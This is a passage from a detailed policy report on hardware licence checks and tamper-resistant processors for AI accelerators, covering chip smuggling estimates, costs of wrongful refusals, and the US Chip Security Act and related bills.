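One kind of block has no random number generator, because it is hard to verify that a generator is working properly. Instead, the block makes each nonce from its ID and a count of licences used, and it stores the count in one-way memory. Writing to that memory requires a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker cut off this supply, the count would stop rising and the block might accept an old licence again.

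Another kind of block avoids public-key cryptography, because a future quantum computer might be able to work out the regulator's secret key from the public one. It uses AES, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key that the block shares with the regulator. This puts secrets on the chip that an attacker could extract, so each block needs a different key. Petrie says a suitable AES circuit takes up 20 square micrometres on an older, 40-nanometre manufacturing process. This looks like a slip, because that area has room for only a few dozen logic gates and AES needs thousands. His claim that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit in less than 1% of a modern chip therefore needs checking.

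The last kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the regulator a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of the bits, and a valid licence has to contain them. Anyone who records the licences gradually learns the bits. After about 100 licences in five years, a forger would know at most half of the 10,000 bits and have to guess about 25 of the 50 in each new licence. Guessing them could take about a year at one guess a second.

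That estimate assumes few restarts. A chip that restarted every week would use about 260 licences in five years and reveal about 73% of the bits. The forger would then have to guess only 13 or 14 bits, which would take a few hours.

### A protected processor with rules that can change

Embedded blocks enforce one factory-set rule, that the chip does not work without a licence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let governments or other parties change the rules after the chip is sold. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the August 2024 memo on tamper-resistant enclosures, appeared on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three April 2025 reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, credits the original concept to David Dalrymple.

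The reports call the extra processor inside the enclosure a guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions that pass between them. It resembles the security module that CNAS (2024) proposed, but it could also examine the chip's work.

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without their approval. The guarantee processors in a data centre could count the operations on their own accelerators, exchange signed totals and block the run before it passed the limit. They could also certify that a finished model was below the limit without revealing the exact total. An embedded block could not do this, because it counts only its own operations and has no information about which model they belong to.

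If the governments later wanted a lower limit, enough of them would have to sign an update. The processor could require an update regularly, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrived. This would deal with owners who avoid updates, but it would also give whoever controls the updates great power over the chips, so the reports would allow rules that require approval from several states.

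*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, the part that connects an accelerator to other servers. Data centres can already replace this part with one from another manufacturer, so existing accelerators might be retrofitted this way. But the processor could not monitor traffic that stayed inside one server, and an owner could swap the controller for an ordinary one unless an enclosure prevented this.

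A guarantee processor is again a single point of control for the whole chip, so it relies on its enclosure to protect it from physical attack. *Technical Options* also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers, which would act by majority vote. The enclosure and the embedded blocks could be used together, since Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for his design. He suggests that later blocks could allow only approved models to run, which would give them some of flexHEG's flexibility.

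### Comparing the three designs

| | Firmware check | Separate security processor | Embedded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | About a year, in Petrie's 2024 estimate | 18 months to four years for the CNAS module; possibly sooner for an add-on | Years, because it needs a new chip design |
| Use on chips already sold | Yes, if they have the necessary security features | Only as an add-on, with an enclosure | No |
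| Correcting errors | Signed update, which an owner may avoid | Signed update, which the processor can require | Not possible in the blocks after manufacture |
| Resistance to physical attack | Weakest | Depends on the enclosure | Potentially the strongest, if the blocks share no flaw |
| Evidence so far | Similar features in other products, but no known licence check on an accelerator | Prototypes of some functions | A paper design based on published circuits |

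A regulator that wanted to apply the check to accelerators already in data centres would have to start with firmware or an add-on. For new chips, embedded blocks are better suited to resisting physical attacks by an owner with a laboratory, while a guarantee processor is better suited to rules that might need revising.

There is little evidence about either hardware design. *Technical Options* mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, which could help to identify what an accelerator is doing. The prototype tests one source of information for a guarantee processor, but not the processor's enclosure or its ability to stop a chip.

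Another prototype, described in the Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance*, lets the owner of an AI model lease it to someone else and keep an off-switch. The model runs in a protected area of an Intel processor. The institute says the prototype may not yet be ready for use because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. The prototype controls access to a model, which is easier than locking an accelerator that its owner can open and alter.

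Outside AI, some sealed security processors have withstood attack for years. *Technical Options* reports that in April 2025 four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. This doesn't show that such an enclosure would work if built around a 700-watt accelerator.

Engineers have published designs for an embedded block's random number generator and signature circuit. Petrie's paper reports neither a test chip nor a simulation of a complete block.

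### What has happened to the timetables

In 2024, Petrie estimated that the firmware work would take one year and the hardware work two to four, which would mean finishing the firmware in 2025 and the hardware between 2026 and 2028. The firmware date passed without any publicly known result. This does not show that the work takes longer than he thought, because he assumed that manufacturers would take it on, and Nvidia has announced no plan to do so.

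*Technical Options* also estimates that adding guarantee processors to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new chips would therefore replace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between late 2030 and late 2034 if they start in January 2027. Embedded blocks would probably take about as long, since they also need new silicon. The flexHEG reports expressed hope for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything but an add-on.

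The Chip Security Act would probably not get the check built into computing circuits any sooner. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require covered exports to have a security mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques feasible on the day it becomes law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would be meant to show whether someone had diverted the chip. A year is too short to design new silicon, and a chipmaker could comply without making the chip refuse to work. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

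### Manufacturers' incentives

The extra silicon is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Embedded blocks would use about 0.5% of the chip's area. As a rough guess, *Technical Options* puts an acceptable increase in data-centre costs at 1–2% in typical cases and 5% where regulations require it. The larger obstacles would be redesigning and testing the chip, and the risk that a faulty block would stop customers' accelerators after sale.

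Nvidia also objects in principle to a hardwired kill switch, which it calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison is imperfect because Petrie's blocks respond to missing licences, not to a remote command. But the objection about permanence applies more strongly to the blocks than to firmware, which a manufacturer can correct.

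O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways a manufacturer could benefit. Governments might allow sales to more countries if they could control how buyers used the chips. A manufacturer could also enforce its own terms, for example by preventing customers from using cheaper gaming chips to train AI in data centres. Access to more countries is probably the stronger incentive, but O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relaxed export controls. Until a government made a firm offer, a company that added the blocks would pay for them while its competitors sold chips without them.

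### Independent testing

A manufacturer that could sell to more countries once its lock passed a test would have a financial interest in the result, so someone else should run the test. Engineers could begin by running one block on a reprogrammable chip and inviting outsiders to find flaws in its logic. They could then build a small test chip with several hundred blocks controlling real arithmetic circuits. Laboratories could attack this chip with lasers and power disturbances, and measure whether defeating one block made the next easier to defeat. The case for embedded blocks depends on that result, which cannot be worked out from the simple calculation in the table above.

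Testers would also need to measure how often the blocks reject valid licences. If one block in a million did so, a data centre with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would have about ten failures at each renewal. A second attempt might clear a temporary fault, but a permanent one could disable the chip.

Foreign buyers would want to know that the finished chips matched the published design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats international trust as a separate requirement from the technology. *Technical Options* suggests scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing the scans with the design. A back door in the design would appear in every chip, so examining a few might be enough if the examiners could recognise some altered transistors among 80 billion. Finding a change that affected only some chips would require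 a larger sample. If an examination destroyed the chip, testing 300 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $7.5 million, excluding laboratory work.

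## Should governments require such checks?

A manufacturer could sell a boot check as an option, and an owner who feared theft might want one. A legal requirement is harder to justify, because it would also bind owners who gain nothing from it. The case for one rests on four premises:

1. Smugglers divert enough accelerators to matter.
2. A check would make those accelerators much less useful to whoever receives them.
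3. The new owners could not cheaply remove the check from thousands of chips.
4. The harm to lawful owners would be smaller than the gain.

Most of the public debate is about location reporting, which is easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone's work and can give investigators leads even if many smugglers evade it. The case for requiring a boot check holds only if all four premises are true.

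### How many chips smugglers divert

Jensen Huang's Senate testimony of 3 December 2026 makes it hard to deny that chips are being diverted. He said he believed smugglers were moving Nvidia's chips and spoke of "sources of leakages" between the company and its customers, as the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* reports. He did not believe that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under US criminal investigation, had diverted any. In 2025 he had rejected the idea that chips were reaching China through other countries, according to a senators' letter described in Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

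CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the diversion of AI chips indisputable but its exact volume unknown. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the amount officials and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

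In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025 for about $787 million, or $45,000 each, based on Malaysian trade records. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 45,000 chips, so if prosecutors are right, this one scheme may have involved more than four times CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024.

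Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's disclosures to the US government understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. The gap shows how easily officials can lose track of tens of thousands of accelerators sold to a single customer, though it does not show that the chips went to China.

Whether 140,000 chips are enough to matter depends on the policy's aim. Nvidia compares smuggled chips with all the computing capacity in China, which makes sense if Washington wants to slow the country's whole AI industry. But if the aim is to keep any one developer or military laboratory from training a leading model, about 100,000 chips in one place could be enough to defeat the policy. The same chips scattered among hundreds of buyers would matter less. Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched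 uranium, partly to keep them from terrorists, who would need far fewer chips.

So the first premise is probably true, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Smuggling may also become more profitable. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Buyers who can't get a chip lawfully will pay more for a smuggled one.

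### Whether buyers would rent instead

An accelerator that will not start is of little use to a smuggler's customer, but if a boot check made smuggling harder, some buyers would switch to renting chips that can pass it. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, opened the hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers already use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

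Renting chips is still worse for the buyer than owning them. A known company runs the data centre at a known address, and it can cut a customer off. A military laboratory may also be unwilling to send secret data to a data centre in Malaysia.

The check could also help to police rentals. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips already on site, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Officials cannot currently enforce that rule through the chips. With a boot check, once someone had discovered a violation, they could stop renewing the licences that the operator's chips check at start-up.

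A requirement would take years to have its full effect, because it would not apply to chips already smuggled. The second premise therefore holds best for new chips and for buyers who need physical possession of the hardware.

### What the check achieves if some owners break it

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that location tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fake, according to former staff members cited by Freedom Bunker. Sen. Tom Cotton's office concedes in a letter supporting the Chip Security Act that "no tool is foolproof".

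That answer is reasonable for location reporting but less reassuring for a boot check. If smugglers learn to unlock their chips, lawful owners still have to renew licences, install updates and put up with mistakes. Copy protection for films and software has the same problem, and can end up inconveniencing only the people who paid.

A rough formula shows how the first three premises combine:

chips denied = D × u × (1 − b)

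The new owners of diverted chips lose the equivalent of D × u × (1 − b) chips to the check, where D is the number of chips diverted in a year, u is the share of a chip's usefulness that the penalty removes, and b is the share of chips whose new owners break the check. Suppose smugglers divert 140,000 chips, the penalty caps each at 10% of full speed, and the new owners break the check on 80% of them. The new owners then lose the equivalent of 140,000 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 25,200 chips. With CNAS's lowest estimate of 10,000 diverted chips, they lose only 1,800.

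The formula leaves out deterrence. A smuggler who isn't sure he can unlock a chip may not buy it, which would lower D. But b could be close to 100% if someone found a software flaw that every chip shared. Nobody has published an attempt to break such a check on a real accelerator, so the third premise is the least certain of the four.

### Twelve thousand wrongful refusals a year

If a million lawful accelerators each renewed their licence once a month and the system wrongly refused 0.1% of renewals, there would be 1,000 wrongful refusals a month, or 12,000 a year. The 0.1% is an assumption, since no accelerator yet has such a system.

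If each mistake takes three days to correct, owners lose 36,000 chip-days a year, or about 0.01% of the million chips' working time. For chips that cost $25,000 and last five years, the lost time is worth about $490,000. At the 5% failure rate assumed earlier, the same million chips would have 50,000 ordinary breakdowns a year. On these figures, scattered refusals would add little to the problems operators already handle.

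Refusals would disrupt small owners more than large ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips would expect ten refusals a month and could keep spares. A hospital with eight chips would have about a 9% chance of at least one refusal in a year, and might have no spare and no staff who knew whom to call.

The average also relies on the assumption that mistakes affect chips at random. A clerk who mistakes a lawful company for a similarly named one on a sanctions list will block all of the lawful company's chips at once. The error rate per owner would therefore matter more than the error rate per chip.

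### When the whole system stops

A failure of the licensing system itself could waste far more computing time than scattered mistakes. If a fault stopped all one million chips for a week, owners would lose 7 million chip-days, as much as they would lose to scattered refusals in 194 years. That is about 19,000 chip-years, or three-quarters of what the check would deny smugglers' customers in a year in the 140,000-chip example. A government might reasonably care more about keeping a chip from a foreign army than about a lawful company's lost work, but it would have to decide how much more.

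Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Many could not restart without help. Spare licences on each chip would protect owners from a short outage at the licensing office, but not from a similarly faulty firmware release.

Nvidia's August 2025 statement is mostly about deliberate attacks. Its example of what can go wrong is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and for which it kept spare keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the plan failed. Nvidia argues that any built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers a similar target.

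An offline licence is less exposed than a remote kill switch to an attacker who wants to shut down other people's accelerators, because a stolen signing key would let forbidden chips run but would not stop lawful ones. The attacker would have to keep genuine licences from reaching the lawful chips, for example by destroying the licensing office's records, and then wait for existing licences to expire. He could also try to insert a fault into signed firmware, but every chip with updatable firmware already has that weakness.

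The government that holds the key could also misuse it. A president could order officials to withhold renewals from an ally during a trade dispute. Foreign governments already worry about this kind of dependence on American suppliers. According to Newsroom America, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says curbs on SpaceX's Starshield satellite network are hampering his country's drone defences, but SpaceX denies throttling the network.

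Supporters of a check can reply that the United States can already stop selling chips, spare parts and software updates to a country. That would do damage, but a data centre could keep running for years on the chips it already had, whereas one that depended on monthly licences could be idle within weeks. Requiring signatures from several countries would make abuse harder, though the United States would then have to let other governments license American chips.

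### Foreign buyers and Chinese chipmakers

Talk of such features alone caused suspicion in China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, Nvidia's export model for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

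American industry groups expect other countries to react in a similar way. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said on 3 March 2026 that his group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) adds that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would make Washington seem to be tightening its control over American AI technology, raising questions about that technology's security, reliability and privacy.

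Six companies took the opposite view in a letter to congressional leaders. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the companies expect verification to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. Both sides are predicting how customers will respond to location checks, and a buyer who would accept those might still refuse a chip that a failed check could disable.

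The next objection is that wary customers would buy Chinese accelerators instead. Nvidia has little left to lose in China, where its data-centre revenue is near zero, according to The Standard. The competition would be in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, which can still buy American or Chinese chips. Chinese companies' sales there would depend on how many good chips they can make. The Match Act, another of the three bills, would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. If it worked, Chinese companies would have fewer chips to sell abroad.

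A boot check could also increase American chip sales. CNAS argued in December 2024 that export controls are sweeping because exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it is abroad. If they could be more confident about who holds it, they might approve customers they now refuse.

Burga gives an example of such a bargain. The Commerce Department offered foreign data centres a type of bulk permission only if they could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and it named timing tests as a possible method. The permission was part of Biden-era rules that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, so the example shows that officials were willing to write such a condition but not how buyers would have responded.

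Requiring the checks as a condition of particular sales is easier to defend than requiring them in every exported chip. A data centre that could not otherwise buy the chips gains access to them in return for the risk, and it can decline. Under a rule for every chip, an existing customer in Japan or Germany would take on the same risk for no benefit. Limiting the requirement to particular sales seems the best answer to the fourth premise, although other chips could still be sold without the checks, and smugglers would look for those first.

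### Who may refuse a licence

If a government refuses an export licence, the buyer never gets the chips. Refusing an operating licence would do more damage, because the owner would already have bought the equipment, installed it and promised it to customers. The owner would therefore need a faster appeal.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be the obvious agency to oversee such checks in the United States. It already handles export licences, though the departments of State, Defense and Energy also approve the final conditions. But BIS is open to political pressure. In January 2026, according to a Semafor account repeated by Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's general counsel told officials working on the terms for H200 exports to China that he was in a meeting with President Trump. "He wants this to go fast," the counsel said. BIS said agencies routinely discuss licence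 conditions with companies. This pressure was for approval, but a rival company or another president could push for a refusal.

The current rules on appeals would not suit operating licences. A company can appeal a BIS decision to the under secretary who runs the bureau, so the bureau judges its own work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would extend that exemption to its own rules.

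If licences lasted a month, the chips would stop before a six-week appeal ended. One remedy would be to keep renewing the licences until the appeal ended, unless officials had evidence of diversion. A smuggler's shell company could use the same rule to gain time, so the chips should also have to keep passing a location test. The law could require written reasons for every refusal and give the final decision to someone outside the bureau. Plain errors, such as a mistyped device ID, should not need an appeal, and the law could set a deadline of a few hours for correcting them.

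### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would not require a boot check. Its sponsors, who include Foster according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025. As introduced, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It would also direct the department to study further safeguards.

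The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that advanced chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The Lobby News reports a vote of 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both could be right, since committees often hold a voice vote first and a recorded one later.

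The revised version gives the government more time and more discretion. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise but quotes the text, compares the two:

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms required | Within 180 days of becoming law | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
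| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If the study finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

The bill would accept site inspections instead of timing tests, and would require only that they be "periodic". Rehman objects that an owner who knew when an inspection was due could hide the evidence.

On 28 June 2026, the bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defence bill. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence restricts where a device works, so the phrase almost exactly describes a boot check on location. A licence check would also hinder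 the chip's functionality.

Under this wording, Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to require boot checks, but the wording does not ban them or limit the department's other export-control powers. The amendment also calls for a study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and lets Commerce require stronger mechanisms afterwards. A future administration might argue that these mechanisms include a boot check, though chipmakers would surely dispute that reading.

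Other parts of the amendment respond to industry's complaints. It does not apply to chips in the United States, and it does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need new hardware. Owners would have a reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before anyone had to report the failure. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but only after finding that they conflicted with national security interests and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips.

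### The defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the Chip Security Act is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, citing several unnamed sources, reported on 15 July 2026 that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the chip bill. According to Kasanmascheff, the defence bill that the House passed had no comparable chip provisions, which suggests that the House did not adopt Huizenga's amendment.

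Reports from 3 December seem to disagree about the status of the bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes them as still under consideration. In it, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gives up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have already agreed to include all three bills, with minimal changes. Timing probably explains the difference, since Marketplace published its report before Huang's hearing that morning, and Scott gave the last approval shortly before the hearing began.

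Eastland relies on unnamed sources, who expected the final text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, so as of early December no US law requires location checks on AI chips. It is unclear whether the final text will keep Huizenga's wording on kill switches and geofences.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster's original plan, from May 2025, was to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act, introduced later that month, included only the tracking. The bill he has announced for 2027 would bring back the licence requirement. Newsroom America reports that an advanced GPU would have to verify its licence before it "could connect", a phrase that could mean before it starts or only before it joins a network.

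He also described private talks with Nvidia about the Chip Security Act. When he raised the technical questions, he says, the company's representatives replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". He says they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If he is right, Nvidia was more confident in private than its trade association was in public, and what it told him contradicts what former congressional staff say it told them in 2025. But the talks concerned location tracking, so they do not show that Nvidia thinks a licence check is practical.

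Foster's party will be stronger in Congress when he introduces the bill. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump, who lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, could veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, it might need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

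Nobody outside Foster's office can judge how his bill would treat lawful owners until he publishes a text. Their treatment will depend mainly on who issues the licences, how long each one lasts, and whether a chip keeps working while its owner appeals a refusal.
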